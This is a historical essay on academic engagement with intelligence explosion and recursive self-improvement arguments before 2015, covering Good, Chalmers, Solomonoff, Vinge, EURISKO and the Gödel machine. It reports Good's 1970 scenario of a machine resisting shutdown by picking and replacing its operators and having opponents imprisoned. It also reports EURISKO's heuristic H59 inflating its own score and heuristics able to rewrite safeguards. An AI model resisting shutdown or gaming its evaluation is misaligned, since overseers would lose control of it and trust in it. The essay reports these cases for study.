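# How academics engaged with intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement arguments before 2015

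## The ideas in question and what counts as academic engagement

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that once a machine is better than humans at designing machines, each generation of machines would design a more capable one, leading rapidly to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. The statistician I. J. Good named the hypothesis in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. For decades afterwards, most of the people who discussed it did so outside universities, on mailing lists and websites, in popular books and at workshops. Some philosophers, computer scientists and economists also took it up. It is harder to say how many did so before 2015, and how seriously, partly because writers used the same words for different ideas.

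### Intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement and speed explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the fullest early analysis of the hypothesis. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers (2012) defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. For example, if every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, fifty such steps multiply the starting intelligence by more than 100. Chalmers offers 100 times the human level as one possible mark of superintelligence. The example assumes that a single number can measure intelligence across very different systems, which Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument but many researchers reject.

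Recursive self-improvement is a process that may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion. A system improves itself recursively when it improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. For instance, a program might rewrite its own search method and then use the new method to look for another rewrite. The gains may shrink with each step. Chalmers considers a series in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The system never stops improving, but it never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. An intelligence explosion could also happen without any machine altering itself, if each one built a separate, more intelligent successor.

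In a speed explosion, the designers get faster but not smarter. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and machines of human ability take over that work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has in theory passed every finite limit.

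Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had already illustrated how speed could increase without intelligence. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. An intelligence explosion could also happen without a speed explosion if machines kept finding better algorithms while their chips stayed the same.

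The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, put runaway growth of this kind into equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, on a scale where R = 1 would buy, in one year and at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff assumed that

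dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In words, spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper at a rate proportional to their number. He set A at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because the growth of c depends on c², c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about four and a half years for R = 1, 11 years for R = 0.1 and a little over 21 years for R = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes it take less than five times as long.

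Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only that growth of at least a hundredfold seemed very likely. He identified the critical assumption as a continued exponential fall in computing costs. He admitted that for technologies not yet discovered, this was "a faith based on performance of the past". The equations describe a growing population of machine researchers on ever cheaper hardware, in which no individual machine becomes cleverer than a human scientist.

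### Three uses of "singularity"

Writers have used the word "singularity" for all of these processes and for many other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools in his post *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent non-profit called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

- **Accelerating change.** Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. In the strong version it follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. Someone who extends the trend in computer chips to name the year of human-level AI is reasoning in this way. Yudkowsky associates the school with the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
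- **Event horizon.** Minds smarter than ours will make the future unpredictable to us. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This is Vinge's use of the word.
- **Intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes the loop. People with brain–computer interfaces, for example, would use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. Yudkowsky names Good and himself as advocates.

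Yudkowsky thought the modest versions support one another but the strong versions conflict. A forecaster who extends chip trends to 2099 has to assume that we can predict events after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which contradicts the strong event-horizon view. The forecaster also has to assume that such minds would not change the pace of progress, which anyone who expects an intelligence explosion denies.

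Chalmers divides the uses of "singularity" differently. In the loose sense, it means rapid change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it means speed and intelligence going to infinity. In the core sense, the only one he uses, it means Good's recursive process, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

The confusion was making discussion difficult well before either of them wrote. In September 1998 subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, debated Vinge's idea for two weeks, largely at cross purposes (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The economist Robin Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, and he tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's own concept. Vinge then reduced his point to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible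 result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it brought would be less understandable than past advances. Neither claim specifies how fast the change would happen. Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

Doubting Kurzweil's curves does not in itself answer Good's argument, and anyone who counts academic responses by searching for the word "singularity" will miss scholars who discussed that argument without using the word.

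### Mathematical universes

The mathematical universe hypothesis is the physicist Max Tegmark's claim that physical reality is a mathematical structure and that all mathematical structures exist. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) proposed a related computational idea, that computing all computable universes may take much less information than computing ours alone. Neither idea implies an intelligence explosion.

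They share a history with it because some of the same people discussed both on overlapping mailing lists. On 15 January 1998 Wei Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, told the Extropians list that he was not sure it was the right place to discuss Tegmark's and Schmidhuber's ideas. Less than four hours later he announced the "everything" mailing list and invited Extropians to discuss the thesis that all possible universes exist there, starting with papers by Tegmark, Schmidhuber and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The lists were still in contact four years later, when Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, sent both lists a reply to Hal Finney, who had also taken part in the 1998 debate on Vinge.

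Some of the researchers worked on both subjects too. *A Computer Scientist's View* cites Schmidhuber's own papers on self-modifying policies and incremental self-improvement, and Chalmers cites Schmidhuber's later "Gödel machines", a theoretical design for programs that improve themselves. Material from the lists also reached papers, as when Schmidhuber cited the archive of Dai's list in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). Given this overlap, if academics avoided the intelligence explosion merely because of who was promoting it, they should have avoided mathematical universes about as much.

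### Chalmers's claim of neglect

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not shown great interest in the singularity, though one might expect them to. He said that Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time", although Good was an eminent academic, and that later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular media and books, and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off.

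In a footnote he listed exceptions:

- Bostrom, for a 1998 article in the *International Journal of Future Studies* and a 2003 chapter on the ethics of advanced AI
- Hanson, for a 2008 article on the economics of the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*
- the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for a 2005 chapter in an Oxford University Press volume
- the roboticist Hans Moravec, for books with university presses in 1988 and 1998

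Chalmers added that Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had held relevant activities more recently. Of the six publications, only Bostrom's 1998 article appeared in a journal. The list omits relevant works that are in Chalmers's own bibliography, including Solomonoff's journal article and a 2008 conference paper by Stephen Omohundro on the drives of advanced AI systems.

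Others repeated the claim, though not always in the same form. Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on Chalmers's article, quoted the passage in full, but his own claim was narrower. He said that mathematicians, AI researchers and futurists had discussed the idea, while philosophers had shown less interest until recently. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *The Singularity* (2012), reported derision "in some quarters" but also growing acceptance, and pointed to research at the Singularity Institute and in Oxford. Neither is independent evidence, since both were written to introduce readers to Chalmers's article. The claim needs to be checked against the literature, separately for each discipline.

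### A scale of engagement

Whether academics "neglected" an argument depends on what counts as attention. The five levels below run from the least to the most demanding.

| Level | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | Names the idea without judging it | Stanislaw Ulam, in 1958, recalls a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" in human history |
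| Stated opinion | Says whether or when it will happen, without reasons that others can check | Vinge ranks possible futures by likelihood in the 1998 Extropians debate |
| Objection to a named premise | Identifies a step in the argument and says why it fails | Igor Aleksander, as Awret summarises him, argues that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability |
| Formal model | States assumptions precisely enough to derive the conclusion or its failure | Solomonoff's growth equations |
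| Empirical test | Builds or measures something whose result could count against the idea | Allen Newell and Herbert Simon try to make their General Problem Solver improve its own methods |

This report ranks each work by the highest level it reaches, and treats a reasoned defence of a premise as equal to an objection to one. The scale measures how far an author exposes a claim to correction, not whether the author is right. Solomonoff's model ranks high even though its dramatic result depends on a cost trend that he took as given. Even a low rank can overstate a source's engagement. Ulam's anecdote about von Neumann barely counts as a mention of the intelligence explosion because, as Vinge noticed, von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind rather than superhuman intellect.

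The empirical examples also have limits. Solomonoff reported that Newell and Simon failed, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had succeeded in several problem areas, had not managed to devise good heuristics for itself. These results concern whether particular programs could improve themselves and leave open what would follow if a more capable one succeeded.

An author's position also needs to be separated from the place of publication. Vinge was in the mathematics department at San Diego State University when he wrote his 1993 essay, but he wrote it for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a slightly changed version. Hanson posted his criticisms of Vinge to a mailing list while he was a health policy scholar at Berkeley. Solomonoff, by contrast, worked outside any university, at Oxbridge Research, but published in the journal *Human Systems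 Management*. One library catalogue labels his article peer reviewed, but that is weak evidence of how the special issue's editors handled it.

A peer-reviewed journal may publish pieces that did not go through peer review. Awret invited commentaries on Chalmers's article from philosophers, scientists, futurists and science fiction writers, and published them alongside submitted ones. In this report, "refereed work" therefore means work that independent experts reviewed before publication, and an invited commentary in a peer-reviewed journal does not automatically qualify.

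Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and brought the argument to a much larger readership, so later authors were often responding to the book instead of to Good or Chalmers. This report stops at the end of 2014 to include the book and its first reviews but exclude the interest that followed, which would make earlier engagement look greater than it was.

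## Good's intelligence explosion argument and its first reception

Good set out the intelligence explosion in one paragraph of a 58-page paper, most of which deals with memory and meaning in the brain. His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
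3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote the paragraph often leave out the condition in step 5. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation at "need ever make" and puts a full stop where Good's sentence continues. The explosion in step 4 doesn't depend on the machine being docile, but without the condition, step 5 reads as a promise. Good also relied on the machine to explain how to control it, which works only if the machine is already cooperative.

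Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the paragraph in 1993, but he thought Good had failed to pursue the "most disturbing consequences". He argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Good had acknowledged the danger, though. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant.

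He was more hopeful in his opening sentence, where he wrote that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. In an extract from his book *Our Final Invention* on Gizmodo, the writer James Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually omit this sentence too. Barrat also reports that Good later wanted to replace "survival" with "extinction".

### What the argument leaves unstated

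Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine would be a better designer than any person. Step 3 also relies on the premise that people built the first such machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that the first machine could be improved and that its designers' skill was the limiting factor.

The argument also treats machine design as a single skill of a single mind. Building a new computer takes chip designers, programmers, materials scientists and factory staff, and a machine that surpassed each of them might still do worse than the industry that built it. Good (1962) partly answered this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* by suggesting that machines could communicate so closely that they acted as one, whereas human committees have to rely on "the slow medium of speech".

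Even a superb designer needs parts, money and test results. Good discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead, "by acquiring new equipment", which addressed its motives but conceded that it needs equipment. In 1962 he also passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural nets may mislead when the nets have too few components. If so, a designer might have to build each new machine at full size to find out whether it worked.

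Step 4 requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly. In Chalmers's series, each gain is half the one before, so intelligence levels off even though steps 2 and 3 hold at every stage. He later stated the missing assumption as his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Yudkowsky began *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

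Good had himself considered a ceiling, suggesting in a note to the 1962 chapter that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can when it grows too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer: smaller neurons might be too noisy, and bigger heads might make people top-heavy. Neither limit would bind a machine, and he thought it "odds on" that machines face no such ceiling. These are good reasons to expect that machines could pass the human level, but they have little bearing on whether each improvement would make the next one easier.

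### The paper and its venue

Good's paper appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a series published by Academic Press. Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff edited the volume. AI researchers had reason to read the series because it included long chapters such as Arthur Samuel's on programming computers to play games and Gordon Pask's, of more than a hundred pages, on artificial intelligence and self-organisation. But editors can accept a chapter without sending it to outside reviewers, so publication there does not mean that Good's paper was refereed.

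The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value is about four pages long. The longest section, at about twenty pages, is on "cell assemblies", the psychologist Donald Hebb's term for groups of neurons that become active together. Good proposed that smaller "subassemblies" stay active after a thought has passed and help bring on the next one. On this theory, the meaning of a remembered statement is a set of subassemblies.

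Good thought a machine would need to represent meaning in order to save storage. If each of two propositions can be worded in a hundred ways, linking every wording of one to every wording of the other takes 10,000 connections, while linking their meanings takes one. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that would learn language by reward and punishment, much as a child does. He included the passage on the intelligence explosion partly to show that such a machine would be worth its enormous cost.

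Good also used his argument to answer the physicist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost, though he gave no calculation for that figure.

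### Earlier versions, 1949 to 1962

Good cited only three works for the explosion, all his own, but others had come close to the idea. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI collected many early statements in a blog post, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In 1949 von Neumann lectured on machines that build other machines. He said that machines below a critical size can build only simpler ones, but that above this size the process can become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself. He was discussing complexity, and a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent.

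In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Turing had in mind computers that learn and improve their own capabilities. In this passage he did not argue, as Good later did, that a machine could design a better designer than itself.

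Good (1951), reviewing Douglas Hartree's book on calculating machines in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, thought a machine would probably cross the threshold from inferior to superior to man once it could do its own programming. He gave this opinion in one sentence, and the rest of the review is about computing hardware and numerical methods.

Good makes the full argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), a lecture he had given at IBM the previous December. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. Near the end, Good supposes that someone has designed a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and uses it to design a better one. He writes that an "explosion" will then "clearly" occur. He says the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines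 handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

The lecture also contains an early argument for a fast takeoff. Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. The argument fails if less intelligent machines are useful too. Three years later, Good himself described machines of modest intelligence that would translate languages and be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information.

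The 1962 version appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology that Good co-edited. He began with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop "explosively", which he defined as far faster than any science had before.

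Between 1959 and 1965 Good also raised the level of ability needed to start the explosion, from a machine that is good at designing machines to one that outperforms everyone at everything. This change makes step 2 hard to dispute but assumes a far more capable machine at the outset.

One of the anthology's associate editors added a reply in brackets at the end of the chapter. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor added that human scientists might have an advantage in some fields because they can draw on experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research. The objection is serious, although the example has aged badly. It counts against explosive progress in every science at once, but it would count against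 the intelligence explosion itself only if designing more intelligent machines were one of the intractable problems.

This bracketed note is an objection to a specific premise, so it ranks above a statement of disbelief. It is also the kind of criticism Muehlhauser asked for in 2012, in the discussion under his timeline, when he sought examples from before 1993. The readers who answered offered none.

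### Later appearances, 1966 to 2000

In 1966 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote in *Scientific American* that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could genuinely improve themselves. He stated this as an opinion in an article for general readers and did not examine its premises.

Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, relied on his earlier argument for the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine and added a discussion of the dangers. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes him explaining why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good called for an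 association to study the implications and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. In 1982 he suggested that people might have to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of designing an ethical one, which again depends on the machine being docile.

At least one other author, Julius Lukasiewicz, closely repeated Good's opening sentence, writing in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974) that man's survival "may depend on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. He thought a merely intelligent person was unlikely to be able to predict the effects, and so he repeated the idea without testing it.

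Solomonoff went further in 1985 by giving growth equations that let readers check what follows from his assumptions. He placed the equations within a sequence of milestones. He expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and machines that could improve themselves five to ten years after that. The last milestone, according to his abstract, was a machine with capacities well beyond a single human's.

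In a passage of *Mind Children* (1988) that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec argued that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous competitive advantages over them. This argument for machine dominance does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Moravec still wanted to develop such machines quickly, because a more capable culture could better survive viruses, asteroids and other dangers. His 1998 book, *Robot*, continued the theme with successive generations of robots.

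Vinge repeated Good's argument and added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He drew more direct replies than Good had, notably in the 1998 Extropians debate.

In his 1998 article, Bostrom used estimates of the brain's computing power and trends in processor speed to argue that superintelligence might arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. The article was mainly a forecast, with only a short passage on the feedback between better AI and better AI designers. Muehlhauser left it out of his timeline because he considered it an attempt to predict when AI would arrive. Hofstadter's symposia of 1999 and 2000 brought the subject to two universities but left later scholars less to cite than papers would have.

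### The speed explosion with delays

Solomonoff's infinity and the simpler speed explosion share a weakness. In the simple version, where each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, the time elapsed after n doublings is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

The total stays below four years only if every part of a cycle speeds up along with the designers' thinking. Manufacturing a chip or running a physical experiment may take as long as before. If each cycle includes a fixed delay of d years, the total becomes

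4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + nd years

The second term grows without limit, so speed no longer becomes infinite by any particular date. The table compares the original case with one that has a three-month delay per cycle.

| Doublings | Speed relative to start | Years without delay | Years with three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.50 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 5.13 |
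| 10 | 1,024 | just under 4 | 6.50 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 4 | 9.00 |

With the delay, design time soon becomes negligible and speed doubles about every three months. Growth is then exponential and still very fast, with a thousandfold gain taking six and a half years in total. With a one-year delay per cycle, the same gain would take 14 years.

The result also depends on the delay staying fixed. After ten doublings, a three-month wait would give the machines the equivalent of more than 250 years of thinking, which is plenty of time to look for ways to shorten it. If each delay were 20 per cent shorter than the one before, the delays would total only 1.25 years, and the limit would return at 5.25 years. The disagreement is therefore about the extent to which faster thinking can replace experiments and factory time.

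Solomonoff's equations contain no delay. Money becomes researchers at once, and their work makes computing cheaper at once. If research instead takes a fixed time τ to affect prices, his second equation becomes

d(ln x)/dt = A c(t − τ)

How fast computing gets cheaper at any given time depends on the size of the research community τ years earlier. If the community was finite then, it stays finite for the next τ years, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

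### Citations and the long silence

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a chapter on the intelligence explosion, list earlier writers on its likelihood and consequences. Only six of them wrote before 2000: Turing, Good, von Neumann, Minsky, Solomonoff and Vinge. The list is incomplete, since it omits Moravec and Lukasiewicz, but it shows how little early work two supporters of the idea cited, even though they had good reason to look for precedents.

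Citation counts by decade for Good's 1965 paper would be hard to interpret, because a psychologist might cite it for cell assemblies and a statistician for its discussion of how to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred. Measuring the reception of the explosion argument would require reading each citing passage. Few uses of the argument have been identified so far. Lukasiewicz echoed the paper's opening sentence in the 1970s and Vinge quoted its main paragraph in the 1990s, while Good himself kept returning to the subject in between.

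Muehlhauser remarked online that his chapter with Anna Salamon would be the first article to cite Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence. The chapter does cite it, but his claim to be first is plausible rather than proven, because he described no search that would rule out an earlier citation. The claim is limited to the discussion of superintelligence, since the paper did attract attention for revealing details of Good's secret wartime work with Turing.

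One explanation for the weak response is that the argument was buried in a paper about something else. An abstract that accompanies the 1965 paper online mentions machines that design better machines, then turns to brain theory without using the phrase "intelligence explosion". The 1970 paper provides a rough test of this explanation, because its abstract says openly that an ultraintelligent machine may arrive within a few decades, emphasises the dangers and proposes an association to deal with them. If Muehlhauser is even roughly right, this openness made little difference. However, the paper appeared in a new journal of environmental studies, where few AI researchers would have looked for the subject.

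Good's speculative tone probably put some readers off, and his forecasts cannot have helped. He offered "no apology" for speculating and called his conclusions primarily opinions. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978, and in the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. A reader in 1990 could easily have dismissed the argument along with the forecasts, although neither the tone nor the dates bear on whether one machine could design a better one.

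The state of AI is a less complete explanation. The programs Good could point to in 1962 played draughts and proved elementary theorems, a long way from designing computers. Yet researchers at the time were often optimistic. According to a 2014 summary of Bostrom's history of the field in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, people had predicted human-level AI since the 1940s, often expecting it soon, but had rarely considered whether it would be dangerous. Doubt that AI would arrive cannot explain why the optimists rarely asked what would follow. It better explains the later periods, when AI research had fallen out of favour.

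A participant in the discussion under Muehlhauser's timeline suggested another reason, that people seldom write against an idea until it becomes popular. That fits the pattern of replies, since Vinge had an audience ready to argue with him and drew far more than Good did. It also makes the lack of published objections before the 1990s poor evidence that experts accepted the argument, or that they had considered and rejected it.

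## Recursive self-improvement as a problem in computer science

Good's argument started from a machine that could design a better machine. Computer scientists who tried to build or specify one had to decide which part of a program makes the improvements, whether that part can also change itself, and how the program distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Before 2015, they had tried two ways of evaluating a change: testing it, or proving beforehand that it would help.

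### Self-improvement and its neighbours

Several processes resemble recursive self-improvement, and the difference lies in what each leaves fixed.

| Process | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with a fixed algorithm | Behaviour, such as the weights a spam filter gives to words | The rule for adjusting the weights |
| Learning to learn | Settings of the learning rule, such as how far to adjust after a mistake | The outer procedure that chooses the settings |
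| Self-modifying code | The program's own instructions while it runs, for example to hide how it works | Possibly its abilities, since the changes need not improve anything |
| Recursive self-improvement | The procedure that produces the improvements | As little as possible |

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) defined the idea in the last row precisely. In his terms, a learner's policy is its modifiable parts, and a learning algorithm is any algorithm that modifies the policy. If the policy includes modifiable parts of the learning algorithm, the learner has a "self-modifying policy" and can change the way it changes itself.

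Ordinary machine learning belongs in the first row. A chess program that trains for a month and beats every human has not improved its training method. The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat made a similar distinction in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), which described a spectrum of learning that starts with rote memorisation and has the discovery of new heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding things out, near the far end.

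### EURISKO

Lenat's earlier program, AM, used 243 heuristics to look for new concepts in elementary mathematics. It did well at first, but it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and its progress stopped. Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 to remove this limit. As Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains, the new program stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so a heuristic could work on other heuristics or on itself.

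In one run, EURISKO followed a rule to generalise any operator that had often succeeded, and applied it to a heuristic called H12. It replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version was flagged as relevant far more often but never was, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

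EURISKO also changed the vocabulary in which it stored knowledge. When its list of parts for computer chips grew too long, it split the list into gates, doped regions, wires and so on. It had less success with its own code. It sometimes improved the code by swapping one Lisp function for a faster near-equivalent, but most of the swaps were useless or introduced bugs. It could also modify its main control loop, but Lenat reported that its attempts to do so had "always resulted in bugs".

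EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and a different EURISKO fleet won in 1982. The program had found loopholes in the rules. For instance, one hit cut a crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that 100 would remain after a hit.

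EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning Lenat deleted the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the 1981 win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, adding that neither could have won without the other. The journalist George Johnson described the same routine. He also noted that the field recording each concept's creator always held Lenat's name at first, but increasingly held the names of heuristics.

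One of those heuristics exposed a problem that any self-improving system has to solve. EURISKO could not reliably improve its methods if it could also change how they were judged. The heuristic, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible value score, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could rewrite any safeguard he added, Lenat eventually put a small part of the code beyond their reach.

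### Why EURISKO's gains ran out

Solomonoff later judged, a little harshly, that EURISKO had failed to devise good heuristics for itself. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful new categories for storing information. But none of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that great mathematicians had left little in the field to discover, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

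Lenat's main explanation concerned representation. AM made discoveries by altering short pieces of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. For example, if a two-line definition describes a set whose members are all sets, replacing "set" with "list" gives a list whose members are all lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Heuristics took up much more code, often over a page for a single condition or action, and a small random change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat and his colleagues spent years dividing heuristics into dozens of smaller fields. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the same alterations began to produce useful heuristics again.

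Lenat and Brown developed this diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* and conceded that learning new heuristics had proved much harder than Lenat expected. The diagnosis suggests one reason why returns might diminish. As a system's ideas grow more complex, the notation that made the early ones easy to find stops fitting, and someone has to invent a better one. EURISKO could add categories, about one for every seven heuristics, but people had made the largest improvement to its notation.

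In September 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast store of common-sense knowledge. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he joked that the answer was 1 September 1994. He planned to let Cyc take over acquiring knowledge on that date, ten years after the project began.

EURISKO tested empirically whether a program can improve its own methods, and the result was a qualified yes. It is a poor test of an intelligence explosion because Lenat counted the heuristics it found but did not measure whether the early ones sped up the discovery of later ones. Other researchers could not rerun the program to check. According to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, the source code was found in the Stanford AI Laboratory's archives only after Lenat died in 2023.

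### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's group had automated the judging that Lenat did by hand. Their "success-story algorithm" periodically checked whether the learner had earned reward faster since each self-modification, and undid those that had not helped. Suppose a learner earns two points an hour, then three after one change, then two and a half after another. The algorithm would keep the first change and reverse the second. It can judge a change only after trying it, and a change that looks good for a while may still be a bad one.

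In the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber replaced the trial with a proof. The design takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. It works as follows:

1. The initial program has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world, and it need not be a good one. The other is a proof searcher.
2. The program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, what its designers know about the environment, and the initial program itself. It can contain its own description without going round in circles, just as a program can print its own code.
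3. A utility function defines success, typically as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life: u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of its life.
4. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It looks for a proof that, at some specified time, running the rewrite gives a higher u than leaving the program as it is.
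5. Once it has such a proof, and if there is still time, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that running it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The term does not imply that the machine becomes the best possible problem solver.

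For example, suppose a machine has ten days left and earns 100 points a day. Rewrite A would earn 110 a day, for a total of 1,100, but would delete the proof searcher. If the machine waits a day, it will find rewrite B, which earns 150 a day, for a total of 100 + 9 × 150 = 1,450. "Leaving the program as it is" includes finding B tomorrow, so it is better than A, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove otherwise. The machine therefore does not take a small gain that rules out a larger one.

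The Gödel machine's guarantee depends on its axioms and utility function. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The machine also has no tendency to become more intelligent for its own sake. Schmidhuber points out that if the best policy is to press the same lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. With different axioms, it might spend ten years of a hundred-year lifetime building faster hardware. Whether a Gödel machine would produce an intelligence explosion therefore depends on which improvements exist and which of them it can prove useful.

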